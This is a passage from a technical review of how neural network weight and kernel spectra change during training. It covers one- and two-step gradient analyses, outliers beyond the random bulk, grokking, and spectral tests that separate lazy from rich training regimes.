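At N = 10,000 and η = 2, this is about 0.017, against a typical $h_j$ of 1. The activation changes by roughly $\sigma'(h_j)\,\delta_j$, plus a term in $\delta_j^2$. The linear terms follow the pattern $a_j$ across neurons, so the output layer can add them up and recover b·x with a strength comparable to the random variation of the activations. The squared terms are so much smaller that their sum over all 10,000 neurons is still too small to detect. The network therefore gets a good approximation of one linear function, b·x, but no nonlinear function.

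This copy is useful even below the BBP threshold. Ba and colleagues proved that the step lowers the test error relative to the random features whenever η, μ1 and μ1* are all nonzero, even for small training sets. At η = 1, the network in the example has no outlier, but its features are already better than before the step. The improvement fades as the network becomes much wider than the input dimension, because very wide random features already come close to the kernel they approximate.

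An outlier can also appear in the conjugate kernel after the step. In simulations, its eigenvector correlated with the labels of fresh training data, and both its position and this correlation matched the Gaussian equivalent model. Ba and colleagues stated this match as a conjecture. They also ran 50 steps with η = 0.2 and found that the predicted test errors stayed accurate early in training. After longer training, the Gaussian equivalence can fail.

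### A step large enough to bend the features

When η grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$, as in μP, the change in the weights is as large as the initial weights in the Frobenius norm. The shift $\delta_j$ becomes comparable to $h_j$, so the curvature of σ matters and Gaussian equivalence no longer holds.

Ba and colleagues could not calculate the exact test error in this case, but they proved an upper bound on it. A neuron that has moved by a suitable amount receives r(β·x) plus the random input it had at the start, where r depends on its output weight. Averaging over many such neurons removes the randomness and leaves a smoothed version of σ. The bound depends on how closely the smoothed function can match the target function g:

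$$\tau^*=\inf_r\ \mathbb E_{z}\Big[\big(g(z)-\mathbb E_{z'}\,\sigma(rz+z')\big)^2\Big],$$

with z and z′ independent standard Gaussians. If n/d is above some constant, the test error is at most

$$10\,\tau^*+C\left(\sqrt{\tau^*}\sqrt{\frac dn}+\frac dn\right)$$

for some constant C.

When σ and g are both erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh, smoothing turns erf(rz) into erf(rz/√3). Choosing r = √3 reproduces the target exactly, so τ* is zero and the test error falls in proportion to d/n. When both are tanh, the match is imperfect but good enough for the network to beat the best linear model, and therefore also the kernels that can do no better than that model, including the network's own conjugate kernel and NTK at initialisation. For other pairs of functions, τ* may be too large for the bound to be informative, and Ba and colleagues expect that learning a good representation generally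 takes more than one step.

The weight matrix has a single outlier under both step sizes. With the numbers of the worked example and N = 10,000, the outlier is at 2.29 for η = 2 and at about 85 for η = $\sqrt N$ = 100. At η = 2, the outlier is clearly separated from the bulk and its singular vector points towards β, but the network still cannot do better than linear regression. An outlier in the weights therefore does not prove that a network can outperform kernel methods.

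### Between the two step sizes

Moniri and colleagues studied what happens when η grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$. Their result follows from the shift $\delta_j$. Its k-th power is proportional to $\eta^k a_j^k (b\cdot x)^k$. If the output layer adds these contributions up over N neurons as well as it can, they reach a size of about

$$\eta^k\, N^{-(k-1)/2},$$

compared with random variation of order one. The feature $(b\cdot x)^k$ therefore emerges when η grows faster than $N^{(k-1)/(2k)}$.

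| Feature that emerges | η must grow faster than | At N = 10,000, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| b·x | constant | 1 |
| (b·x)² | $N^{1/4}$ | 10 |
| (b·x)³ | $N^{1/3}$ | 22 |
| (b·x)⁴ | $N^{3/8}$ | 32 |

These thresholds leave out constant factors. Each new feature adds an outlier to the spectrum of the activation matrix, which has one row per example and one column per neuron, but the weight matrix keeps its single outlier. Counting the polynomial features the network has gained therefore requires passing data through it, because the weight spectrum shows only how far that one outlier has moved.

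Moniri and colleagues proved that the test error stays flat while η is between two thresholds and drops when it crosses one, provided the target contains a matching component. They tested this with 300 input dimensions, 500 neurons and 1,000 examples for each stage of training. One target was linear with label noise, and the other was linear plus a quadratic part with the same variance as that noise. The two test errors fell together while the network learned the linear part, then separated once η exceeded about $n^{1/4}$, where the quadratic feature becomes available. Moniri and colleagues note that the errors can converge slowly to their theoretical values.

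The network learns the quadratic part only if there is also a linear part, because all the features are powers of b·x and b contains β only through μ1*. If μ1* is zero, the limiting error does not improve.

The information exponent describes how hard a target is in this respect. Any reasonable function of a Gaussian variable z is a sum of Hermite polynomials,

$$H_1=z,\quad H_2=z^2-1,\quad H_3=z^3-3z,\ \dots,$$

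which are uncorrelated with one another. The information exponent is the index of the first one that appears in the target with a nonzero coefficient. It is 1 for tanh, 2 for z² and 3 for $z^3-3z$. (Constants do not count.) Moniri and colleagues cite a result that a single gradient step needs on the order of $d^\kappa$ examples to find β if the information exponent is κ. For d = 1,000 and κ = 3, that is about a billion. This is a limitation of the gradient step, and other estimators, such as the matrix estimate that Bruna and Hsu describe for z², need far less data.

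### Exact test errors for the largest steps

As η approaches order $\sqrt N$, the number of polynomial features grows without limit, so we can no longer describe the spectrum by adding outliers one at a time. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) replaces the trained weights with a simpler random matrix that has one spike of the same strength and alignment with β. The paper then calculates this model's test error with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

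In their analysis, Gaussian equivalence holds again, but only conditionally. For a fixed value of the input's projection on the spike, the activations behave like noisy linear functions of the input, with coefficients that depend on that projection. The network can therefore learn a nonlinear function of the projection, but only a linear function of everything else. In simulations with N = d = 2,000 and a tanh target, the function that the network computed along β was a straight line without the gradient step and closely followed the tanh curve after a step with 2.5d examples.

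The formula also shows what one step cannot learn. If all output weights start at the same value, the nonlinear function must be a combination of only two fixed curves, whose shapes depend on σ and the step size. The test error generally stays above zero even with unlimited data for the gradient step, when the spike points exactly along β. Starting the output weights at several different values adds more curves, because neurons with different output weights move by different amounts.

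Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, proved these results for a gradient step that uses more than order d examples. With only order d examples, the part of the gradient outside the spike has some directional structure that Cui and colleagues' model ignores, but their predictions still agreed closely with their simulations of real networks.

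Dandi and colleagues also confirmed that varied output weights help. In a network with 2,048 ReLU neurons and a tanh target, starting the output weights at two or four values instead of one markedly lowered the test error. With the erf activation, a single starting value restricts the network to S-shaped functions that only rise or only fall, and a second value removes this restriction.

For steps this large, the bulk of the activations' spectrum also becomes wider, with a longer tail. Dandi and colleagues attribute this to the polynomial outliers, which become so numerous that they merge with the bulk. In their model, the spectrum also has one extra outlier for each distinct initial value of the output weights. They call these outliers spurious because they come from assuming that these weights take only a few values.

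### The kernel that the step creates

With its hidden weights fixed after the step, the network is again a kernel method, but its kernel now depends on the labels. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, worked out what this kernel looks like for single-index targets with information exponent 1. For wide networks it is close to

$$k_1(x,x')=k_0\big(\Gamma^{1/2}x,\ \Gamma^{1/2}x'\big),\qquad \Gamma=A\,I+B\,\beta\beta^\top,$$

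where $k_0$ is the conjugate kernel at initialisation. The number A stays close to 1 unless η is of order $\sqrt N$. In the notation used above, B is approximately $\theta_2^2\,d/N$.

The new kernel is thus the old one applied to inputs stretched along β. In the worked example, with N = d = 10,000, B is 2.07 at η = 2, so the stretch factor is 1.75. At η = 20, the factor is about 14. The stripe model of Paccolat and colleagues shows the same effect over a full training run.

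For ReLU networks, Lobo and colleagues proved that the spike adds a term proportional to B to the kernel's eigenvalue for β·x, but adds nothing to the eigenvalues for linear functions of directions perpendicular to β. The kernel's leading eigenfunction, which initially depends only on the length of the input, gains a component quadratic in β·x. These formulas hold for steps smaller than order $\sqrt N$, where the higher-order corrections are negligible.

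The test error of a trained ReLU network of width 400, on inputs with 300 dimensions, approached that of the new kernel as the number of examples grew. The comparison favours the kernel because its formula includes β, whereas the network had to learn β from the data.

### What a second step adds

One step moves every neuron along the same vector b, so the network can learn at most one direction from it, and only through the linear part of the target. Moniri and Hassani analysed a second step, with learning rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ that grow as $N^{q_1}$ and $N^{q_2}$, where both exponents are below 1/2.

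The second gradient differs from the first because the neurons have moved. The slope of neuron j on example i no longer averages to the constant μ1. If $c_k$ is the coefficient of $H_k$ in the activation function (so that $c_1=\mu_1$), the average slope after a shift δ is

$$c_1+2c_2\,\delta+3c_3\,\delta^2+\dots,\qquad \delta=\eta_1\,c_1\,a_j\,(b\cdot x_i).$$

Each power of δ contributes its own direction to the gradient,

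$$b_k=\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,(b\cdot x_i)^k\,x_i,$$

so the second update can have rank greater than one. The contribution of $b_k$ to the weights has a spectral norm of order $\eta_2\,(\eta_1/\sqrt N)^k$, and it stays visible in a wide network if

$$k\le\frac{q_2}{1/2-q_1}.$$

If $q_1+q_2$ is less than 1/2, no new direction appears, and two steps on the same data amount to a single step with learning rate $\eta_1+\eta_2$. The number of new directions rises quickly as $q_1$ approaches 1/2.

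Whether these directions have anything to do with β depends on the data used for the second step. Suppose the target is $y=z^3-3z$, with information exponent 3, and the second step uses the same examples as the first. The vector b already contains the term $y_i x_i/n$ for every training example, and the squared length of $x_i$ is about d, so

$$b\cdot x_i\approx\frac dn\,y_i+\text{noise}.$$

The second step in effect cubes the labels, because the direction $b_2$ then includes an average of $(d/n)^2\,y_i^3x_i$. Although y is uncorrelated with z, the average of zy³ is 324, so the cubed labels have a linear part that points along β.

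If the second step uses fresh examples, the new example's own label contributes nothing to b·x, and this mechanism disappears. Moniri and Hassani proved that the network then cannot learn directions with an information exponent above 1. Researchers had already found that reusing data helps in networks much narrower than the input dimension. The new result extends this to networks whose width is comparable to the input dimension.

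The experiment testing this prediction used N = 20,000, d = 14,000, n = 40,000, the tanh activation, and learning rates of about 20 and then 53. By the formula, directions up to k = 2 should be visible. Since tanh is odd, $c_2$ is zero and $b_1$ drops out, which leaves b and $b_2$. With reused data, the weight matrix had one outlier after the first step and two after the second, as predicted. The larger outlier's singular vector was still b, which is unrelated to β, and the smaller one's pointed towards β. With fresh data, no singular vector aligned with β.

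## How does the spectrum change over a whole training run?

The formulas for one or two gradient steps mostly describe a signal independent of the random initial weights. A full run takes thousands of steps, trains every layer and continues until the network fits its data. By then the learned directions have developed from the initial weights and depend on them.

### One network trained in four ways

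Wang and colleagues trained the same network from the same initial weights in four ways. The network had one hidden layer of N = 1,500 tanh neurons and used the NTK parameterisation, and they trained both layers. The n = 2,000 training examples had Gaussian inputs x of dimension d = 1,000. Each label was a smooth function of β·x, plus noise and a small term that depends on the length of x. For comparison, they also computed the test error of kernel regression with the network's initial NTK.

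| Training method | Learning rate | Weight spectrum afterwards | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all examples | 5 | Unchanged bulk | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 0.1 | Unchanged bulk | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | Bulk plus one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Kernel regression | – | – | 0.319 |

The two networks whose spectra did not change did slightly worse than kernel regression. The network whose spectrum had an outlier had 25 percent lower error than kernel regression, and the network trained with Adam had 34 percent lower error. Adam also produced the conjugate kernel most aligned with the labels. A heavy tail alone does not explain Adam's result, because a network that started from heavy-tailed random weights predicted badly.

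Wang and colleagues then varied only the learning rate of SGD and trained each time until the training loss was below 0.00001. Below a certain learning rate, the largest singular value of the weights stayed at the edge of the bulk, and its singular vector had little overlap with β. Above that rate, an outlier appeared and the overlap rose. The leading eigenvectors of the conjugate kernel and the NTK also became aligned with the labels. Ba and colleagues derived the same kind of threshold for a single step, but here it appears at the end of training. All of these networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so we could not have told them apart by training loss.

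### What the invariance theorem proves

Wang and colleagues also proved that the bulk stays where it is under certain conditions. They train only the hidden layer, with gradient descent on all examples, and let N, d and n grow at fixed ratios with N a large enough multiple of d. The training loss then falls exponentially to zero, even for learning rates that grow in proportion to n. Throughout training,

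$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert W_t-W_0\rVert_F\le R,$$

where the constant R does not grow with the network.

The singular values of $W/\sqrt d$ are of order 1, and this bound limits the sum of their squared shifts to R². If R is 2 and there are 1,000 singular values, training could shift all of them by about 0.06, or it could shift one by 2 and leave the rest unchanged. Neither changes the histogram in the limit. The theorem therefore rules out a change in the bulk but not a new outlier. The same holds for the spectra of the conjugate kernel and the NTK.

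A stronger result holds early in training. If the number of steps and the learning rate stay fixed as the network grows, the change in the weights vanishes, so no outlier can appear. Wang and colleagues point out that the theorem for the full run does not establish whether the network has left the kernel regime. In their experiment, the outcome depended on the learning rate.

### Outliers that were there before training

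A kernel matrix depends on the data as well as the weights, so it can have outliers before any training. Wang and colleagues found such outliers in the NTK of small convolutional networks for sorting CIFAR images into two classes. Gradient descent left the NTK's spectrum unchanged and reached 79 percent test accuracy. SGD made the tail of the spectrum heavier and reached 84 percent, and Adam made it heavier still and reached 86.4 percent. No new outliers appeared in any of the three networks, because the initial NTK already had some. A kernel's spectrum should therefore be compared with its own spectrum before training. A weight matrix has a simpler reference, because its initial entries are independent random numbers.

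The leading eigenvalue can also shrink unexpectedly during training. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model already trained on general text, to classify tweets by sentiment. The largest eigenvalue of its conjugate kernel first fell and then rose. Meanwhile, the matching eigenvector became more aligned with the new labels, so the kernel was adapting to the task even while its largest eigenvalue shrank.

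### A model in which the timing has a formula

In these experiments, the outliers appeared at some point during training. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, calculate that point for a simple model. A single matrix W with d inputs and N outputs learns to copy a teacher matrix $uv^\top$, where u and v have length 1. The data are unlimited and Gaussian. Each gradient step then moves W a fraction η of the way to the teacher, so after t steps

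$$W_t = q\,W_0 + (1-q)\,uv^\top,\qquad q=(1-\eta)^t .$$

The random part shrinks while the signal grows. Suppose that W is square and that its initial bulk ends at 2. After t steps the bulk ends at 2q, and the signal produces an outlier if its strength, 1 − q, exceeds q. This happens when less than half of the initial weights remains. For other shapes and initial sizes, the outlier appears at

$$t_c=\frac{\ln\!\big(1+(N/d)^{1/4}\,\sigma_0\big)}{-\ln(1-\eta)},$$

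where $\sigma_0/\sqrt d$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With N = d and η = 0.1, the outlier appears after 7 steps if $\sigma_0$ is 1 and after 23 steps if $\sigma_0$ is 10.

The largest singular value alone gives a misleading picture of this process. It falls from 2 to 1 by the time the outlier appears, then to about 0.83, before rising to its final value of 1. The outlier stands out only against the bulk at the same point in training, so comparing it with the initial edge at 2 would wrongly suggest that the network had learned nothing.

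For any η between 0 and 1, an outlier eventually appears. With N = d and $\sigma_0$ = 1, it appears after the first step if η is above 0.5. When η is between 1 and 2, training overshoots the teacher at each step but still converges, and above 2 it diverges. Park and colleagues calculated the corresponding first-step boundaries for networks with tanh and ReLU activations. In simulations, these boundaries roughly separated the successful settings from the others after 75 steps.

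The noise of small batches also affects the spectrum. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) tracks this effect in simulations of 100 teacher-student pairs, each with a 16 × 32 weight matrix. The eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ moved to the teacher's values when the initial weights were small and the ratio of learning rate to batch size was low. When that ratio was 128 times higher, the noise spread the eigenvalues out. When the initial weights were very large, the eigenvalues moved slowly and never reached the teacher's values. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, model this noise as a random force on the squared singular values, which push one another apart as they drift. Their model produces a bulk with a power-law tail.

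The whole bulk shrinks in the copying model of Park and colleagues but is unchanged in the theorem of Wang and colleagues, because the gradients differ. Each of the N outputs in the copying model starts with its own random error, so the gradient has full rank and training removes all of the initial randomness. A network with a single output has one error signal per example, and its updates have only a few dominant directions, so most of W0 survives training.

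### Signals that depend on the initial weights

Lauditi and colleagues explain why the learned signal and W0 are not independent in a real network. Each example's update to a hidden layer is the outer product of two vectors, the activations φ coming into the layer and the error signal g at its outputs.

Both φ and g depend on W0. The layer multiplies φ by its weights, so the inputs to its neurons contain W0φ, and g depends on those inputs through the slope of the activation function. The error signal that reaches the layers below contains $W_0^\top g$. Those layers change in response to it, so the activations φ at later steps also depend on W0.

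A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let W0 be square with a bulk that ends at 2, and add a signal $\theta uv^\top$ in which v is a random direction independent of W0. Under Baik and colleagues' rule, v stands out if its variance is more than twice that of the other directions, so the combined matrix must stretch v by more than √2. W0 alone stretches v by a factor of 1.

The same signal strength θ can produce an outlier in one network but not in another, depending on the direction of u relative to W0v. If u is independent of W0, the signal adds a vector of length θ perpendicular to W0v, so the total stretch is $\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$ and an outlier appears when θ exceeds 1, as before. If u points in the same direction as W0v, the lengths add up to 1 + θ, and an outlier appears when θ exceeds 0.41. If u points in the opposite direction, the signal must first cancel W0v, so an outlier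 appears only when θ exceeds 2.41.

Lauditi and colleagues derive a condition that covers the general case. As in the independent case, they solve for the overlaps with the learned directions, but the terms that connect u and v through the noise no longer average to zero. The theory describes these terms using correlations and responses. Correlations measure how similar the vectors φ, or the vectors g, are at different steps. Responses measure how much one of these vectors would change if the signal reaching it through W0 changed slightly.

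For a run with S rank-one updates, these quantities fill a matrix A(z) with 4S rows and columns, where z is a possible eigenvalue of $W^\top W$, suitably scaled. The overlaps solve a set of linear equations with this matrix, and they can differ from zero only if its determinant is zero. So each z outside the bulk with

$$\det A(z)=0$$

is the position of an outlier. At the start of training there are no updates and no solutions. The first step at which a solution exists is the BBP time, when the first outlier leaves the bulk.

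To test the theory, the researchers trained a tanh network with 10 input dimensions and three hidden layers on the single-index target z + z²/2. The theory accurately predicted how the largest eigenvalue of the hidden weights grew during training.

The size of the outliers depends on the output scale α. In the mean-field scaling, α is $c/\sqrt N$, and a larger c moves the network towards the kernel regime. If the learning rate is adjusted so that the output changes at a comparable speed for different values of c, each update to the hidden weights contains a factor of 1/c. A larger c therefore weakens the signal but leaves the edge of the bulk in place, so the outliers appear later or not at all. In the linear networks that Lauditi and colleagues simulated, a smaller c gave larger outliers after the same number of steps.

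### Outliers and the largest stable learning rate

The theory holds for nonlinear networks if the width grows while the batch size and the number of steps stay fixed. The amount of computation grows as S³. A run of 1,000 steps with batches of 100 examples has 100,000 updates, so the matrix A(z) would have 400,000 rows. For realistic tasks, Lauditi and colleagues therefore tested the theory's general predictions instead of the exact formula.

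In residual convolutional networks (ResNets) of different widths trained on CIFAR-10 under μP, the bulk of the spectrum in an early convolutional layer had not shifted after thousands of steps, but a few singular values had left it. These outliers followed nearly the same course at width 256 as at width 2,048.

To study the effect of width in more detail, they used deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and number of examples are comparable. A network with C outputs produces C outliers. Under μP, the spectral norm of the updates stays the same as the network widens, so the outliers appear at about the same step at every width. Under the NTK parameterisation, the norm shrinks, so wider networks take longer to produce outliers, and sufficiently wide networks produce none.

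The growth of outliers affects how large a learning rate a network can tolerate. Gradient descent becomes unstable along an eigenvector of the tangent kernel when the learning rate times the eigenvalue, divided by the number of examples, exceeds 2. In a linear network, part of the tangent kernel consists of the squared singular values of the weights, so a growing outlier raises the kernel's largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue climbs during training until it approaches the stability limit, which researchers call the edge of stability. In the simulations, it climbed faster with a larger learning rate.

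Under μP, the largest eigenvalue followed nearly the same path at every width once the outlier had appeared, and the largest stable learning rate barely changed with width. Under the NTK parameterisation, both depended strongly on width. This may explain why, under μP, developers can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. The derivation covers linear networks with few outputs. For tasks with very many outputs, such as language modelling, Lauditi and colleagues found that training reshapes the bulk itself.

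### Outliers made of noise

Not every outlier that grows during training contains something useful. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, split the hidden weights of a network with one hidden layer into two parts,

$$w_j = m_j\,\beta + w_j^{\perp}.$$

The first part lies along the teacher's direction β, and the second is perpendicular to it. Because the inputs are Gaussian, their component perpendicular to β is independent of the label. SGD uses one new example at each step, with mean-field scaling.

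One might expect the perpendicular weights to remain structureless, since each step pushes them along a new random direction. The update to neuron j is

$$\Delta w_j^{\perp} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\,e\,a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x^{\perp},$$

where e is the error on the current example and $x^\perp$ is the perpendicular part of the input. All neurons share the error e, and the output weights $a_j$ change slowly. The pattern of the update across neurons is therefore similar at every step, even though the input direction is always new. When the updates accumulate, the repeated pattern across neurons multiplies a sum of random input vectors. The result is close to a matrix of low rank, and it can produce an outlier.

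Demir and Doğan measured this over 2,000 training steps with N = d = 1,000, a tanh target and ReLU neurons. At initialization, the eigenvalues of the perpendicular weights extended up to 4. After training, the largest eigenvalue averaged 63.3 over five runs. Halving both the network size and the number of steps roughly halved this eigenvalue, but its contribution per neuron stayed at about 40 percent of the mean squared weight along β.

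The outlier harms predictions because a test input's random component along the outlier's direction shifts many neurons at once. These shared shifts do not cancel in the output, as independent ones largely would. Demir and Doğan show that this effect adds a nonnegative term to the test error.

They then compared four ways of training a network with N = d = 300. Random features, with only the output weights trained, did worst. Taking one large gradient step on the hidden weights and then training the output weights did better, and ordinary SGD on both layers did better still. The lowest test error came from a version of SGD that froze the direction of each neuron's perpendicular part and trained only its length. The paper notes that this comparison does not isolate the harm done by the outlier, because the frozen version also stopped the perpendicular weights from growing in size. The frozen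 version also requires knowing β in advance. The theorems assume smooth activation functions, so they do not cover these ReLU simulations.

The useful part of the weights, the components $m_j$, quickly became almost proportional to the output weights $a_j$. When the researchers imposed this proportionality on the frozen version and also fixed the perpendicular lengths, the number of trainable parameters fell from 90,300 to 301, but the test error was essentially unchanged.

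If the noise outlier has the same pattern across neurons as the useful signal, the two merge into a single outlier in the full weight matrix. Its singular vector lies between β and a random direction. With the numbers above, its squared overlap with β would be roughly 0.7.

### Which directions settle first

In networks trained on real data there is no known β, but one can still follow the singular values and vectors. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, does this for four kinds of network: an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a small language model. Its main summary of a spectrum is the effective rank,

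$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j},$$

which Yunis divides by the number of singular values. If 100 singular values are all equal, the sum is log 100, or about 4.6, and if one of them is far larger than the rest, it is close to 0. The measure falls when outliers grow and also when the bulk shrinks around them, so it does not separate these two cases.

Effective rank fell during training in nearly all the weight matrices of the four networks. The largest singular values grew fastest, and their singular vectors reached their final directions before the others did. The large singular values also matter most for the function the network computes. When Yunis removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last, training and validation losses stayed close to those of the full network.

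These results resemble the exact solutions for linear networks, in which the largest singular values rise first. But those solutions usually assume that neighbouring layers share their singular vectors. In the four networks, this alignment was absent at the start, developed weakly among the leading singular vectors, and then became more diffuse. So the linear theory predicts the right outcome here even though its usual assumption does not hold.

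The directions that settle early also depend on the particular run. Yunis trained a network for a while, then continued from that point twice with different orders of the training data. If the split came late enough, the two final networks shared their leading singular vectors, and averaging their weights also gave a good network. Networks that started from different random weights shared almost none of these vectors. This may be partly because hidden neurons have no fixed roles, so the same neuron can respond to different patterns in different runs.

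### True labels and random labels

To find out whether the spectrum reflects learning or only fitting, Yunis trained networks on true labels and on random ones, which contain no pattern to learn. A fully connected network reached zero training error on both, but its middle layers ended with a much lower effective rank when the labels were true. Early in training, the leading singular vectors of neighbouring middle layers aligned in both cases, but they stayed aligned only with true labels. The networks used no weight decay, so the difference came from the data.

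An image classifier and a speech recogniser gave similar but weaker results, and the speech recogniser did not fit the random labels completely. The comparison suggests that the concentration of the spectrum provides information that the overall change in a network does not, since the change in the NTK did not distinguish true from shuffled labels in Göring and colleagues' convolutional network.

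Weight decay makes the spectrum more concentrated. It penalises the sum of the squared singular values, while the training loss depends mostly on the largest ones, so shrinking the small ones reduces the penalty with little effect on the loss. In all four networks, stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank, until it was so strong that all the weights collapsed towards zero. Moderate weight decay sometimes improved performance on new data.

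### Grokking as a late departure from the kernel regime

Weight decay can also change the spectrum long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers study this in grokking experiments, where test accuracy can jump thousands of steps after the network has fitted all the training examples. The task is usually modular addition, in which the network learns to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p.

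Yunis reproduced grokking in a small transformer that learned modular addition and in a 12-layer network that learned to classify digits. In both, validation loss dropped at the same time as the effective rank of the weights. When the transformer trained on only 30 percent of the possible sums without weight decay, neither drop occurred during the run. With 90 percent of the sums, it found low-rank weights and generalised from early on even without weight decay, so weight decay is not the only way to reach such weights.

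Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain why the change comes so late. They consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, no bias terms and squared loss, with a weight decay coefficient λ. Because of the penalty, training never brings the error exactly to zero. If the tangent kernel stays fixed, the fraction of the target that remains as error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ is

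$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda}.$$

With 2λ = 0.01, the remaining error is about 1 percent of the target for a pattern with eigenvalue 1 and 50 percent for a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01. This relative error is largest for the patterns that the current kernel represents badly.

This error continues to push on the weights and so on the kernel. Pracher and colleagues follow one pattern that the task requires. If the remaining error settles quickly compared with the kernel, the eigenvalue for this pattern changes as

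$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=2\lambda\left(\frac{a\,y}{\Lambda+2\lambda}-\Lambda\right),$$

where y is the size of the pattern in the target and a measures how strongly the error raises the eigenvalue. The first term is the growth that the error causes, and the second is the shrinkage that weight decay causes. When λ is small, Λ grows until it reaches about $\sqrt{ay}$.

Both terms contain the factor λ, because only weight decay produces the error that drives the growth. The number of steps before the network generalises is therefore proportional to 1/(ηλ), so halving the weight decay or the learning rate doubles it. Test accuracy can jump suddenly even though Λ grows smoothly, because an answer counts as correct only once the right output exceeds all the others, and many test examples can pass that point at nearly the same time.

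The formula also predicts that when weight decay is too strong, the eigenvalue levels off too low for the network to answer new sums correctly, and that with still stronger weight decay the network cannot fit even the training data.

Pracher and colleagues tested these predictions on a grid of 84 × 90 combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ, training each network for 24,000 steps with p = 23. Where ηλ was small, the networks only memorised. The boundary between memorising and generalising networks followed η ∝ 1/λ and turned upwards at stronger weight decay, as predicted. The networks that generalised first passed 10 percent test accuracy after a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). In a grid of 42 × 45 small transformers, the time to pass 80 percent accuracy scaled the same way, although the derivation does not strictly apply to transformers.

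The researchers fitted constants in the grid's curves to the observed boundaries, so the grid tests the shape of the boundaries but not their exact position. The theory also assumes that a is positive and nearly constant, which does not follow from the training equations.

The scaling law alone cannot show that grokking involves feature learning. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with fixed features also generalise late, after a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). Their evidence for a change of regime comes from the NTK, which they measured between steps 3,000 and 20,000 in a network that learned addition with p = 97. Training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time, but the kernel's leading eigenvectors, as functions of the answer, became increasingly clean waves. Modular addition requires sums of such waves, so the kernel was still adapting to the task after training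 accuracy had stopped visibly improving.

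## Can the regime be read from the trained weights alone?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who trained the networks themselves, so they had the initial weights and the training data, and in teacher-student experiments they also knew β. Someone who downloads a trained network may have only its final weights. Thamm and colleagues proposed estimating each layer's regime from how much its weight matrix differs from a random one. This worked on the image classifiers they studied, but it can miss learning, and outliers in the spectrum can have causes other than learning.

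### Three tests for randomness

The method starts from the hypothesis that a weight matrix contains no information at all, and looks for deviations.

The first step is to fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to the singular values. Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge to the smallest observed singular value, then adjust the upper edge and the variance until the curve matches the bulk. Singular values above the fitted edge are candidates for learned directions.

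The second step looks at the gaps between neighbouring singular values, rescaled so that the average gap is 1 everywhere in the spectrum. In a large random matrix, a gap of size s has a probability density very close to

$$P(s)=\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4},$$

a formula known as the Wigner surmise. It contains no adjustable parameters and holds for many kinds of random matrix. Random singular values repel one another, so small gaps are rare: only 0.8 percent are below a tenth of the average, compared with about 10 percent for unrelated numbers. A companion test counts the singular values in longer intervals. The variance of this count grows only logarithmically with the interval's length for a random matrix, but in proportion to the length for unrelated numbers.

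The third step examines the singular vectors. If the matrix is random, the m entries of a singular vector look like draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.044 for m = 512. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares each vector's entries with this Gaussian and gives a p-value, which averages 0.5 for random vectors and is close to zero when the entries are clearly not Gaussian. Thamm and colleagues average the p-values over 15 neighbouring vectors to reduce the scatter.

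### What the tests find in each regime

Thamm and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network, with its three hidden layers of 512 neurons, at several output scales α. These are the results for the second hidden layer:

| | Rich (α = 0.5) | Typical (α = 1) | Lazy (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 52.7% | 55.2% | 50.4% |
| Singular values | Most outliers | Some outliers | Almost unchanged |
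| Gaps between neighbours | As in a random matrix | As in a random matrix | As in a random matrix |
| Singular vectors that look non-Gaussian | Largest and smallest singular values | Largest singular values | None |

The spectrum and the singular vectors put the three networks in the right order, but the gaps between neighboring singular values do not distinguish them. A matrix with 512 singular values has 511 gaps, and a few outliers affect only a few of those. The gaps also matched the Wigner surmise in AlexNet and VGG19, two large networks trained on more than a million photographs. The gap test therefore shows that the bulk is still random, which justifies fitting a random-matrix law to it, but does not show whether the network has learned features.

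Accuracy was highest in the middle of the range. Three networks trained at α = 1 from different random starts reached 54.7, 55.1 and 55.2 percent, so the 2.5-point lead over the rich network is probably not due to chance.

Chizat and colleagues' definition of lazy training suggests a more direct test, which is to compare the network's accuracy with that of its linear approximation around the layer's initial weights. If the two are about equally accurate, the layer trained lazily. Thamm and colleagues also ran this test across a range of α. The linearised network was much less accurate than the real one when α was below 1, nearly as accurate when α was above 1, and roughly in between at α = 1.

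The linearisation test needs the initial weights, labelled data and the gradient of the network's output for every input, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. The spectral tests need only one singular value decomposition of the trained weight matrix, but the linearisation test gives a graded answer that can be compared across architectures. Thamm and colleagues compared the full set of spectral tests at only three values of α, so nobody can yet convert a number of outliers into a degree of laziness.

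The linearisation test also showed differences between layers of the same network, which a single label for the whole network would hide. The first layer was richer than the second, the third was lazier, and the output layer, which has only ten outputs, was lazy at every α.

### Learning that the spectrum misses

The lazy network's second hidden layer passed every test for randomness, but it had learned something. When Thamm and colleagues reset only that layer to its initial weights, test accuracy fell from 50.4 to 42.3 percent.

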